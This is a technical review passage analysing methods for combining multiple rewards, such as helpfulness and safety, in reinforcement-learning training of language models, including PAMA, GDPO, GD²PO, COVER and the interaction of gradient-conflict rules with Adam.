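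Suppose a response is more helpful than the baseline but less safe, with an advantage of +1.0 for helpfulness and −0.8 for safety. Adding the two gives +0.2, so training makes the response slightly more likely, which is the wrong direction if safety should take priority. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this "advantage priority inversion". Its method, PAPO, shrinks a secondary advantage that conflicts with the primary one, by an amount that depends on their relative sizes.

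### Using the smallest advantage (PAMA)

PAMA, which He and Maghsudi propose as a cheap replacement for MGDA, first sets negative advantages to zero:

$$A_i = \max(A'_i,\, 0),$$

where $A'_i$ is the ordinary PPO advantage for reward $i$. They call this variant Noon PPO, for "no negative", and argue that it avoids unstable updates from ambiguous or error-prone examples.

PAMA then moves MGDA's minimum-norm problem from the gradients to the advantages. For a single token with probability ratio $\rho$, the gradient of the surrogate for reward $i$ is $A_i \nabla_\theta \rho$, or zero once clipping applies. For weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ that are not negative and add up to 1, this gives the bound

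$$\|c_1 g_1 + c_2 g_2\|^2 \ \le\ (c_1 A_1 + c_2 A_2)^2\, \|\nabla_\theta \rho\|^2.$$

The last factor does not depend on the weights, so PAMA minimises only the first one, which requires no gradients. A weighted average of two numbers can take any value between them. The solution is the value in that range closest to zero:

$$s^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min(A_1,A_2) \le 0 \le \max(A_1,A_2),\\ \min(A_1, A_2) & \text{if both are positive},\\ \max(A_1, A_2) & \text{if both are negative}. \end{cases}$$

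Noon PPO has already removed the negative values, so the last case never occurs. The two steps together reduce to

$$A_{\text{PAMA}} = \max\big(0,\ \min(A'_1, A'_2)\big).$$

A response therefore contributes to the update only if it beats the baseline on every reward, and its smallest advantage sets the size of its contribution. The response with +1.0 and −0.8 contributes nothing. One with +1.0 and +0.3 contributes 0.3, the same as one with +0.3 on both. Strictly speaking, the rule applies to each token, because PPO estimates advantages per token.

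A response with advantages of −0.5 for helpfulness and −3.0 for safety also contributes nothing to the update. PAMA is meant to improve safety, yet it never directly lowers the probability of a dangerous response. That probability falls only as other responses become more likely.

The rule is also sensitive to scale. If safety advantages are typically a tenth the size of helpfulness advantages, the safety advantage will be the minimum for most of the responses that count. MGDA similarly favours the shorter gradient.

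### What the bound and the proof leave out

For a single token the bound is exact, because both gradients are multiples of the same vector. But MGDA works over a whole minibatch, in which every token contributes a different vector. He and Maghsudi omit the expectation over the batch for simplicity and state that this does not affect the derivation. With the expectation included, however, each reward has an advantage for every token instead of a single number, and the closed form no longer applies. MGDA also uses one pair of weights for the whole minibatch, while the closed form chooses a new pair for every token.

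What gets lost is the direction of each contribution. Suppose a minibatch contains two responses, with advantages of (1.0, 0.6) and (0.2, 1.0) for helpfulness and safety. Making the first more likely moves the parameters along a vector $s$, and making the second more likely moves them along $-s$. The two gradients are

$$g_1 = 1.0s - 0.2s = 0.8s, \qquad g_2 = 0.6s - 1.0s = -0.4s.$$

The gradients of the two rewards point in opposite directions, so MGDA would stop. PAMA uses each response's smaller advantage and moves along $0.6s - 0.2s = 0.4s$, which lowers safety even though both responses beat the baseline on both rewards.

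He and Maghsudi nevertheless prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point. They assume smooth losses, bounded rewards and a small enough learning rate, which is fairly standard. But their notation adds a more restrictive assumption by treating the policy as a single number with one gradient vector. Every objective's gradient is then a non-negative multiple of that vector, so the gradients can never conflict, and the proof doesn't cover the conflicts that PAMA is supposed to resolve.

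Even there, the argument has a gap. The guaranteed improvement in an objective is proportional to the difference between its advantage and the smallest advantage, so it is zero for the objective with the smallest advantage. The proof uses the sum of the improvements over all steps to show that the updates must shrink to zero, but this does not follow if the improvements may be zero. A zero update also would not show that the policy had reached a stationary point, because PAMA's update is zero whenever no sampled response beats the baseline on both rewards.

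### PAMA's gains in harmlessness came with shorter answers

He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and with a method they call MGDA-UB. Sener and Koltun used that name for an approximation based on gradients with respect to a network's shared features, but He and Maghsudi's version applies the minimum-norm rule to ordinary signed advantages. Apart from some clipping details, it differs from PAMA only when a response falls below the baseline on both rewards. MGDA-UB then makes the response less likely, while PAMA ignores it. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about MGDA on gradients.

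| Model | Reward | Weighted sum | MGDA-UB | PAMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | Positive sentiment | 1.62 | 1.47 | 2.32 |
| | Length | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | Harmlessness | −0.13 | −0.28 | 0.44 |
| | Length | 5.35 | 9.08 | 3.14 |

When GPT-2 was trained to write film reviews that were both positive and long, PAMA clearly did best on both rewards, with training curves averaged over eight random seeds. These two goals have no obvious conflict, however. PAMA's better results may come entirely from ignoring negative advantages, which could have been tested by comparing it with a weighted sum that also ignores them.

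On LLaMA-2, PAMA had the best harmlessness score and the worst length score. The three methods rank in opposite orders on the two rewards, although He and Maghsudi write that PAMA "effectively optimizes both". The length reward is the number of characters divided by 140, so responses averaged about 750 characters with the weighted sum, 1,270 with MGDA-UB and 440 with PAMA. Shorter responses have less room for harmful content, which could account for some of the difference in harmlessness. A weighted sum with more weight on harmlessness might have reached a similar balance.

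The scale of the rewards may also have contributed. Length scores were much larger than harmlessness scores, which would tend to make harmlessness the smallest advantage. But MGDA-UB has the same tendency and produced the longest responses, so scale alone can't explain the results. This run and one on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL each used a single seed, so it's hard to tell a method's effect from chance.

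### Putting the rewards on the same scale (MO-GRPO and GDPO)

Two methods deal with scale by normalising each reward before adding them. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's combined advantage depends mostly on the reward with the widest spread. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the combined advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO divides each reward's centred scores by that reward's standard deviation within the group, which makes both correlations 0.71.

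In one test of MO-GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B was trained to translate English into Chinese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. After training with GRPO, 68.7% of the outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training, because the model had learned to score well on readability with other text. With MO-GRPO, the share fell to 5.6%. GPT-4o-mini preferred the MO-GRPO model to the starting model in 71.7% of comparisons, and preferred the GRPO model to the starting model in 33.2%.

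Most of this advantage disappeared once the readability reward included a penalty for text that wasn't Chinese. GRPO then won 71.5% of comparisons and MO-GRPO 74.0%. In English-to-Japanese translation, normalising with a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured before training, also prevented the problem. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a reasonable reward scale is what matters, not normalisation within each group. A weighted sum with suitable fixed weights would also provide such a scale. They also warn that equal weights can be wrong for objectives with different priorities, such as safety and style.

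*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum and then normalises it across the whole batch, so that advantages don't grow as developers add rewards. Its main argument concerns pass-or-fail rewards. In a group of two responses, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the better response passes one more test than the other or two more. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, before the batch step. GRPO gives different outcomes the same advantages less often when the rewards come from learned reward models, because these seldom produce identical scores.

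Normalisation does not resolve a disagreement between rewards, though. Suppose three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All the totals are 1, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. Liu, Dong and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, which is true of each reward separately. But the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still sum to zero. The response with advantages of +1.0 and −0.8 still has a combined advantage of +0.2.

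GDPO's clearest gain over GRPO came on mathematics problems, with rewards for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. After GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B answered 29.4% of AIME 2024 problems correctly and exceeded the limit in 6.5% of responses. After GRPO, the figures were 23.1% and 10.8%. Before training, they were 29.8% and 91.5%.

Changing the weights did not reliably set priorities. When Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong responses barely changed. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. The same approach could handle safety by giving the helpfulness reward only to responses that pass a safety threshold, without an extra backward pass.

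*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' log of reinforcement learning runs, supports this approach over plain normalisation. None of its four GDPO variants beat a baseline that made the secondary rewards depend on correctness. *What Broke & Why* attributes this to normalisation diluting the correctness signal, but the comparison is imperfect because one variant also ran out of memory.

Adding normalised advantages can also count the same information twice. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, remove the correlation between rewards before adding them. This only rescales the sum when two rewards have equal weights, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it gives the second reward a negative weight once the correlation exceeds about 0.47, so training pushes that reward down. They observed such a reversal in a mathematics run with two nearly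 identical rewards.

### Filtering out responses with conflicting advantages (GD²PO)

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, start from GDPO's separate advantages and remove responses on which the rewards disagree. Their hard filter drops any response with one positive and one negative advantage. A softer filter keeps a response if

$$\frac{|A_1 + A_2|}{|A_1| + |A_2|} > \tau.$$

The ratio is 1 when the advantages agree and 0 when they cancel completely. For +1.0 and −0.8 it is 0.11, so the response fails the threshold of 0.8 that Liu, Liu and colleagues used for helpfulness and safety. At that threshold, a response with conflicting advantages passes only if one advantage is less than a ninth the size of the other. The table shows the combined advantage for four responses under each rule, before any batch normalisation.

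| Helpfulness, safety | GDPO | PAMA | GD²PO, hard filter | GD²PO, soft filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1.0, −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1.0, −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| +1.0, +0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| −0.5, −3.0 | −3.5 | 0 | −3.5 | −3.5 |

Unlike PAMA, GD²PO still lowers the probability of responses that score below average on both rewards. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that filtering stops opposing signals from cancelling, but a response whose advantages nearly cancel already has little influence on the sum. The hard filter matters most for lopsided cases, such as advantages of +1.0 and −0.1, where it discards a clear signal.

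GD²PO also multiplies each prompt's update by the fraction of its responses that pass the filter. If one response in four passes, the update gets a quarter of its usual weight. Liu, Liu and colleagues justify this on the grounds that an update based on fewer responses is noisier. As a side effect, prompts on which helpfulness and safety often disagree, such as requests for dangerous information, may have the least influence on training.

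The gains on helpfulness and safety were small but consistent. For Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three datasets, the hard filter raised usefulness from GDPO's 5.06 to 5.16 and harmlessness from 6.14 to 6.24. The same reward models supplied the training rewards and the test scores, and the results for this task include no measure of spread across runs.

### Learning from pairs of filtered responses (GPDPO)

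The filter compares each response with its group's average, so its decision depends on which other responses the policy sampled. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tool-calling tasks with rewards for correctness and length. Enlarging the group from 4 to 64 responses changed the decision for 16% of the tracked responses. Of the responses the filter removed, 23% matched the correct sequence of tool calls exactly.

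GPDPO keeps the filter but also looks for pairs of responses in which one Pareto-dominates the other. For example, the response with advantages of +1.0 and −0.8 dominates one from the same group with +0.4 and −1.0. For every such pair that includes a filtered response, GPDPO adds a loss similar to DPO's,

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_w - u_l)\big),$$

where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the average changes in the log-probability of the better and worse responses' tokens since sampling. Only filtered responses receive gradients from this loss. The trainer adds it to the policy loss, so there is still only one total to differentiate.

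Dominance doesn't depend on the scale of either reward, so it avoids a problem that affects PAMA and plain sums. But dominance is purely relative, so in the example GPDPO raises the probability of one unsafe response relative to a worse one.

Qwen3-1.7B trained with GPDPO correctly answered 65.0% of the 597 questions in API-Bank, a tool-use benchmark, compared with 62.5% when trained with GD²PO. That is a difference of 15 questions, from one evaluation of one training run per method. Qwen3-4B answered three more questions correctly with GPDPO than with GDPO, and did slightly worse with GD²PO than with GDPO. Xu and colleagues did not test helpfulness and safety.

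### A separate policy for each reward (PRISM)

Liang and colleagues avoid merging the advantages at all. Their method, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy per reward and one shared "negative" policy that learns what bad responses look like. All of them use the same language model, and a short learned prefix selects which policy is active. To generate text, PRISM combines their logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token:

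$$z = \alpha_1 z_1^{+} + \alpha_2 z_2^{+} - \gamma z^{-}, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - \gamma = 1.$$

The helpfulness policy learns to make the example response more likely, and the safety policy learns to make it less likely. The developer can change $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ after training, whereas the other methods in this section fix the balance during training.

This flexibility gives up much of the compute saving that motivates working with advantages. With two rewards, PRISM runs three policies in parallel during both training and inference, and compute grows accordingly. Some gradient conflict also remains, because both positive policies update the shared language model.

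On Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM scored 3.17 for usefulness and 3.65 for harmlessness on Alpaca prompts, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 for GRPO on the summed rewards. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness rose by only 0.02. GDPO scored slightly below GRPO on Alpaca, so separate normalisation does not reliably help with these two objectives.

### Conflicting advantages can produce compatible gradients

Suppose a minibatch contains the response with advantages of +1.0 and −0.8 and another, for a different prompt, with −0.2 and +1.0. If making either response more likely moves the parameters along the same vector $s$, the gradients are

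$$g_1 = 1.0s - 0.2s = 0.8s, \qquad g_2 = -0.8s + 1.0s = 0.2s.$$

A step along $s$ improves both rewards, but PAMA and GD²PO's hard filter ignore both responses and make no update. Adding the advantages, as GDPO does, gives a step that improves both rewards.

More generally, let $s_j$ be the gradient of response $j$'s log-probability and $A_{ij}$ its advantage for reward $i$. Leaving out clipping and constant factors, the inner product of the two gradients is

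$$g_1^\top g_2 = \sum_j \sum_k A_{1j}\, A_{2k}\; s_j^\top s_k.$$

A filter that checks whether one response's advantages have opposite signs considers only the terms with $j = k$. A minibatch of 512 responses has 512 of these terms and 261,632 cross-terms, which involve two different responses. Most cross-terms are probably small, because unrelated responses tend to have nearly perpendicular gradients, but together they can change the sign of the total.

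Liu, Liu and colleagues found that conflicts between advantages persisted throughout helpfulness–safety training on Alpaca prompts. In the same kind of run, Fang and colleagues found no conflicts between minibatch gradients when using PCGrad. The comparison is loose because the language models and training settings differed, but it suggests that the distinction between advantage conflicts and gradient conflicts matters in practice.

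A single advantage per response also does not show where in the response a problem occurs. An otherwise helpful answer may be unsafe because of one sentence, yet GRPO gives every token the same safety advantage, and a filter discards the whole answer. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) introduces MRTPO, which instead assigns each reward's advantage to the tokens it concerns. MRTPO runs the policy over its own response with and without the information that the reward checks, such as a formatting rule. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most get most of the advantage. This works for rewards with explicit criteria, but a learned safety model outputs only a score, so there is no obvious information to add or remove.

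## Why an objective can still get worse

In practice, rewards can fall even in runs where the gradients hardly conflict, although an update that improves every reward to first order should not make any of them worse. Lu and Jiang documented these declines by running nine multi-objective methods on the same tasks and models.

### Accuracy fell although the gradients agreed

In their main tests, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, an instruction-tuned version of it, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH-500, with 0-or-1 rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Five of the methods set weights on the rewards: equal fixed weights, dynamic reward weighting, a Lagrangian method, Tchebycheff scalarisation and PAMA. The other four use separate losses or gradients: MGDA, GradNorm, Navon and colleagues' bargaining method (Nash-MTL), and FAMO, an approximation to MGDA that needs less computation. The first version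 of the study, from February 2026, did not include Nash-MTL or FAMO, and neither version includes PCGrad or CAGrad. The main runs used a policy-gradient algorithm without clipping.

Lu and Jiang define interference as one objective falling from its peak while another improves, where the fall is larger than both the noise between evaluations and 15% of the objective's range. This happened in 19 of their 30 runs, including runs with their own method, and accuracy was the objective that fell each time.

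Eighteen of the 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On the instruction-tuned model, accuracy started at 48%, peaked between 53% and 58%, and ended between 38% and 46% under every method except PAMA, which barely changed the model. Responses shrank from 530 tokens to between 90 and 340. On the base model, accuracy fell 14 points from its peak with equal fixed weights and 42 points with MGDA. MGDA's drop was the largest of any method, although it has the strongest guarantee of common improvement.

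On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, by contrast, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. With equal fixed weights, accuracy fell 20 points as responses shrank to about 210 tokens, and PAMA failed to learn. This is not very surprising for PAMA, because it learns only from responses that beat the baseline on every reward, which here means being correct, clear and short at once.

The split between model families persisted at larger sizes. Accuracy fell from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, from 50% to 38% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 74% to 51% on Ministral-8B, but rose from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B-Base. At the end of training, Qwen3-8B-Base still wrote about 650 tokens per answer, while the others wrote about 100. The conciseness reward is probably a major cause of the drops. It rewards responses that are shorter than the running average of all earlier ones, so the threshold falls as the model's responses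 get shorter, and a model can end up with too little room to reason.

A control run shows that unstable training is not the main cause. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base trained on accuracy alone ended at 53.5%, about 6 points below its peak. With all three rewards at equal weights, it ended at 35.9%, about 14 points below its peak.

The cosines between the per-reward gradients nevertheless stayed mostly non-negative on all three small models and drifted towards zero. If no two gradients conflict, even the plain sum is safe to first order, because

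$$g_i^\top (g_1 + g_2 + g_3) \ \ge\ \|g_i\|^2.$$

PCGrad would have projected almost nothing. Either the measured cosines were misleading or the damage came from something the first-order argument leaves out.

Other tasks failed in other ways. On IFEval, Lu and Jiang rewarded the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model for following constraints, for conciseness and for "helpfulness", which they scored as the number of words divided by 150, capped at 1. Before training, the model scored about 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.50 for constraints. Conciseness started at its maximum of 1 because of how it was defined.

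| Method | Helpfulness | Constraints followed | Conciseness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Dynamic reward weighting | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Lagrangian | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Tchebycheff | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| PAMA | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| MGDA | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| GradNorm | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| FAMO | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

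Tchebycheff collapsed to one-token answers, and PAMA to answers of the maximum length. MGDA largely avoided making any objective worse here, but nearly all of its improvement was in word count, the easiest of the three objectives to raise. GradNorm's result provides little evidence about balancing objectives by progress, because its pseudocode measures progress with surrogate losses.

### The covariance law

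Lu and Jiang's explanation looks at responses instead of parameters. Suppose that training could adjust the probability of each response directly, making it proportional to $p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}$, where $s$ is the total training score and $\eta$ is a small step size. The expected value of reward $i$ then changes by

$$\eta\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_y(r_i, s)\big] + O(\eta^2).$$

An objective rises, to first order, if the responses with higher total scores also tend to score higher on that objective. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into

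$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, s) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j).$$

The term with $j = i$ is the reward's own variance, which always helps. The objective falls only when negative covariances with the other rewards outweigh this term, which can happen when an easy reward has a large weight.

Consider a prompt with two possible responses. A detailed but dangerous one scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and a careful one scores 1 for each. With equal weights, the totals are 3 and 2. If the policy gives the dangerous response with probability $p$, then

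$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_2, s) = p(1-p)\,(1 - 0)\,(2 - 3) = -p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$ the covariance is −0.25. A step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises $p$ to 0.525 and lowers expected safety from 0.5 to 0.475, which matches the law. Each further step adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the dangerous response. After 50 steps the policy gives that response 99.3% of the time, even though the expected total score rises at every step.

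This is ordinary gradient conflict in a different geometry. In the example, the helpfulness and safety gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so PCGrad and MGDA would both stop. More generally, if a policy can adjust every response separately, the covariance serves as the inner product. A neural network can't adjust each response separately, because a step computed on one prompt also changes its answers to others.

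The law did well on IFEval. The covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of training prompts, far more than for any other objective. Only helpfulness and conciseness declined under equal fixed weights.

The covariance between an objective and the total score was a poor predictor of the failure that motivated the study. In the MATH-500 runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the covariance for accuracy was negative on almost no prompts, yet accuracy fell from about 50% to 36%. Similarly, on MBPP, a set of programming problems, the covariance between passing the tests and the total score was positive, yet the share of programs that passed fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19.

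Lu and Jiang acknowledge these exceptions and attribute them to the law being local, meaning that it describes one small step and not the result of many. Shared parameters could matter too. Shorter answers do no harm on easy problems, so training shortens them there, and this change may spread to problems that need longer reasoning. To explain why an objective gets worse in some models and not in others, Lu and Jiang also analyze when training on the total score can stall. The analysis depends on quantities that require too much computation to calculate for modern language models, so the explanation remains a hypothesis about Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

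### Raising a weight when the covariance is low

The covariance is cheap to monitor, since it needs only rewards and advantages that the trainer already has. Lu and Jiang turned it into a method called COVER, which appeared as CTWA in the first version of the study. After each update, COVER measures the covariance within each prompt's responses between reward $i$ and the weight that each response received in the update. This weight is the response's advantage times its probability ratio, with clipped tokens counted as zero. COVER keeps a running average $\bar c_i$ of the covariance and compares it with a target $c_i^*$:

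$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + 0.05\,\max(0,\ c_i^* - \bar c_i), \qquad w_i = e^{u_i}.$$

A reward's weight rises while its covariance is below the target and otherwise stays the same, but its share of the total weight can still fall.

In single runs, COVER lost 4 points of accuracy from the peak on both Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, while equal fixed weights lost 14 and 20. This advantage did not appear in repeated runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base with an accuracy target of 0.15, the value in the study's list of settings. There, COVER lost an average of 16.5 points over three seeds, and equal fixed weights lost 14.9.

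A target of 0.40 did help, cutting the loss to 10.1 points and raising final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%. But the covariance normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16 and never came near the target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step until it made up 74% of the total. At this setting, COVER amounts to a steady shift of weight towards accuracy, which lowered conciseness from 0.96 to 0.86.

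COVER also reacts too slowly to a sudden collapse. When Lu and Jiang trained a model to summarise news articles, coverage of the reference summary fell by nearly half in the first ten steps. By then COVER had raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%. Coverage ended at about 0.05 with or without COVER.

### What Adam does to the combined update

The guarantees of PCGrad and MGDA apply to the vector that the trainer hands to the optimiser. They would carry over to the policy if the optimiser simply moved the parameters along that vector, but language-model training almost always uses Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of past updates and another, $q$, of their squares, and moves each parameter $k$ in proportion to

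$$\frac{\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat q_k} + \epsilon},$$

where the hats mark a correction for the averages having started at zero. Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*, point out that the averaging and the division can each undo a conflict-free direction.

The effect of the division is clearest on the first step, when both averages contain only the current vector $v$. The ratio is then $v_k / |v_k|$, which is 1 or −1. For the example pair $g_1 = (4,-6)$ and $g_2 = (1,2)$, Adam turns the PCGrad update $(7.22, -1.72)$ into $(1,-1)$. The inner product of this new update with the safety gradient $g_2$ is $1 - 2 = -1$, so safety falls, although the PCGrad update would have raised it.

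| Rule | Combined vector | Adam's first step | Change in helpfulness | Change in safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | (5, −4) | (1, −1) | 10 | −1 |
| PCGrad | (7.22, −1.72) | (1, −1) | 10 | −1 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | (3.22, −0.57) | (1, −1) | 10 | −1 |
| GradNorm, $\alpha = 0$ | (3.42, 0.21) | (1, 1) | −2 | 3 |
| MGDA | (1.53, 0.58) | (1, 1) | −2 | 3 |

Before Adam is applied, every rule in the table except the plain sum improves both rewards. Afterwards, none does, and PCGrad and CAGrad produce the same update as the plain sum. In this example, no step that moves both parameters by the same amount can improve both rewards.

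Two parameters exaggerate the problem. In a large model, suppose that within each layer $\ell$ the entries of $v$ and $g_i$ behave like draws from a joint normal distribution with mean zero, and let $\sigma_\ell$ be the typical size of the entries of $v$ in that layer. A sign-like step then changes objective $i$, on average, by

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\ \sum_\ell \frac{g_i^{(\ell)\top} v^{(\ell)}}{\sigma_\ell}$$

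per unit of learning rate. If $\sigma_\ell$ is the same everywhere, this has the same sign as $g_i^\top v$ and the guarantee survives. If it varies, layers with small entries count for more than they did when the rule chose $v$. An objective that gains in the layers with large entries and loses in the others can then fall. Cai and colleagues' finding that conflict differs a lot between parts of a model makes this a realistic worry.

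The averaging matters at every later step. With the usual setting of $\beta_1 = 0.9$, only a tenth of $m$ comes from the current update. Suppose recent updates averaged $(5,-4)$, which may have improved both rewards at the policy's earlier parameters, and MGDA now proposes $(1.53, 0.58)$. The new average is about $(4.65, -3.54)$, which lowers safety by 2.4.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning*, found that in a vision network with two tasks, the combined gradient agreed with both tasks' gradients, but the optimiser's running average of gradients was less aligned with either. Setting $\beta_1$ to zero in Adam, which removes this averaging, improved their overall score, where lower is better, from 7.3 to 3.5 for MGDA and from 12.4 to 9.1 for CAGrad. Standard deviations were as high as 4.6 over three seeds, so the evidence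 for MGDA is weak. With Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises each update, the same change worsened CAGrad's score from −2.4 to 121.

Removing the averaging isn't a real solution, because averaging also suppresses noise. In a toy problem, Zhou and colleagues found that training without it oscillated and, from some starting points, never reached the Pareto front. They see momentum as resolving conflicts gradually over many steps. This may be good enough for the final model, but it is a weaker claim than saying that every objective improves at each update.

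Hattler and colleagues address this by skipping every parameter that Adam would move in the opposite direction to the conflict-free vector and enlarging the remaining changes to compensate. On three problems in which a network learns to solve a differential equation, this reduced the error by 19% to 28%. However, this method only enforces agreement with the combined vector, not with each reward's gradient. In the example pair, the step $(1,-1)$ already has the same signs as the PCGrad update, so no parameter is skipped and safety still falls.

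A stricter mask would keep only the parameters on which Adam's step and both gradients have the same sign. In the example it leaves $(1,0)$, which improves both rewards. Hattler and colleagues reject it because the share of parameters it updates halves with every added objective. With two rewards, it would keep roughly a quarter if signs were random. One could also project Adam's finished step whenever its inner product with $g_1$ or $g_2$ is negative. With two rewards this adds little computation, since both gradients are still in memory.

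### Long steps, clipping and the KL penalty

Even without Adam, a first-order gain is only a promise about small steps. If $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient of $J_i$ can change, the bound that Lu and Jiang use is

$$J_i(\theta + \eta v) - J_i(\theta) \ \ge\ \eta\, g_i^\top v - \frac{L}{2}\,\eta^2 \|v\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is positive only when $\eta < 2 g_i^\top v / (L\|v\|^2)$. MGDA guarantees that $g_i^\top v \ge \|v\|^2$, so any step size below $2/L$ will not make any objective worse. PCGrad has no such uniform limit. In the example, its safety gain is 3.8 and its squared length is 55, so the bound guarantees that safety improves only for step sizes below $0.14/L$. MGDA's update is shorter, but even measured by distance moved, it can go about three times as far as PCGrad before losing that guarantee.

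Nobody knows $L$ for a language model. PCGrad's convergence proof, as *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* restates it, requires a step size of at most one over the equivalent constant for the average loss. Adam makes this limit harder to satisfy because it moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient is. Once a reward levels off, the first-order gain shrinks while the second-order loss stays about the same size. Lu and Jiang kept the learning rate constant, so this effect could have contributed to accuracy peaking early and then sliding. The accuracy-only run slid by 6 points, which suggests that the effect wasn't the main cause.

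Clipping can prevent the combination rule from detecting a conflict. Suppose training has pushed the probability ratio of a harmful token down to 0.75, and the token's advantage is −2 for safety and +1 for helpfulness. Because the ratio is below the lower limit of 0.8, the token adds nothing to the safety gradient, but it still adds to the helpfulness gradient. The update therefore pushes the token's probability back up, and PCGrad detects no conflict with safety on this token. The harm is limited, because the safety gradient returns once the ratio rises above 0.8. Clipping did not cause the falls in accuracy either. When Lu and Jiang repeated the 30 runs with GRPO's clipping, 21 showed interference instead of 19, and again all but one were on Qwen2.5 models.

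A KL penalty added after the rewards have been combined is outside the guarantee altogether. The actual change in safety is proportional to

$$g_2^\top v - \beta\, g_2^\top g_K.$$

If $\beta g_K$ is $(3,1)$ in the example, the penalty turns PCGrad's safety gain of 3.8 into a loss of 1.2, while helpfulness still gains 33.2. Developers deliberately accept some of this loss. AdamW also applies weight decay after the gradients are combined. The penalty can't explain MGDA's poor result, because Lu and Jiang set it to zero in the MGDA runs.

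### Both gradients share their sampling noise

The trainer never sees $g_1$ and $g_2$ themselves. It estimates both from the same $B$ sampled responses:

$$\hat g_i = \frac1B \sum_{j=1}^{B} A_{ij}\, s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is again the gradient of response $j$'s log-probability, called its score vector. The inner product of the two estimates is the average of $B^2$ terms of the form $A_{1j} A_{2k}\, s_j^\top s_k$, one for each pair of responses.

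Assume for simplicity that the responses are independent and that the baseline does not depend on them. Each of the $B(B-1)$ terms with $j \ne k$ then has the expected value $g_1^\top g_2$. The $B$ terms with $j = k$ pair a response with itself, and each has the expected value $\mathbb{E}[A_1 A_2 \|s\|^2]$. Together,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g_1^\top \hat g_2\big] = \Big(1 - \frac1B\Big)\, g_1^\top g_2 \;+\; \frac1B\, \mathbb{E}\big[A_1 A_2 \|s\|^2\big].$$

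GRPO's group averages change the constants, but the second term remains. Measured conflict therefore depends partly on whether the two rewards agree on the sampled responses, not only on whether the objectives pull the parameters in different directions.

Dividing by $B$ does not make the second term negligible, because a single response's score vector is usually far longer than the average gradient. Suppose that the true gradients are equally long with a cosine of −0.5, that the noise in each estimate is twice as long as the true gradient, and that the two advantages have a correlation of 0.4 and are unrelated to the length of $s$. The measured cosine is then about

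$$\frac{-0.5 + 4 \times 0.4}{1 + 4} = 0.22.$$

A real conflict looks like agreement, so PCGrad does not correct it. With 16 times as many responses, the measured cosine would be about −0.32. When noise is much larger than the signal, the measured cosine approaches the correlation between the advantages. This effect might partly explain why Fang and colleagues' PCGrad run had no conflicts and why the cosines in Lu and Jiang's were non-negative.

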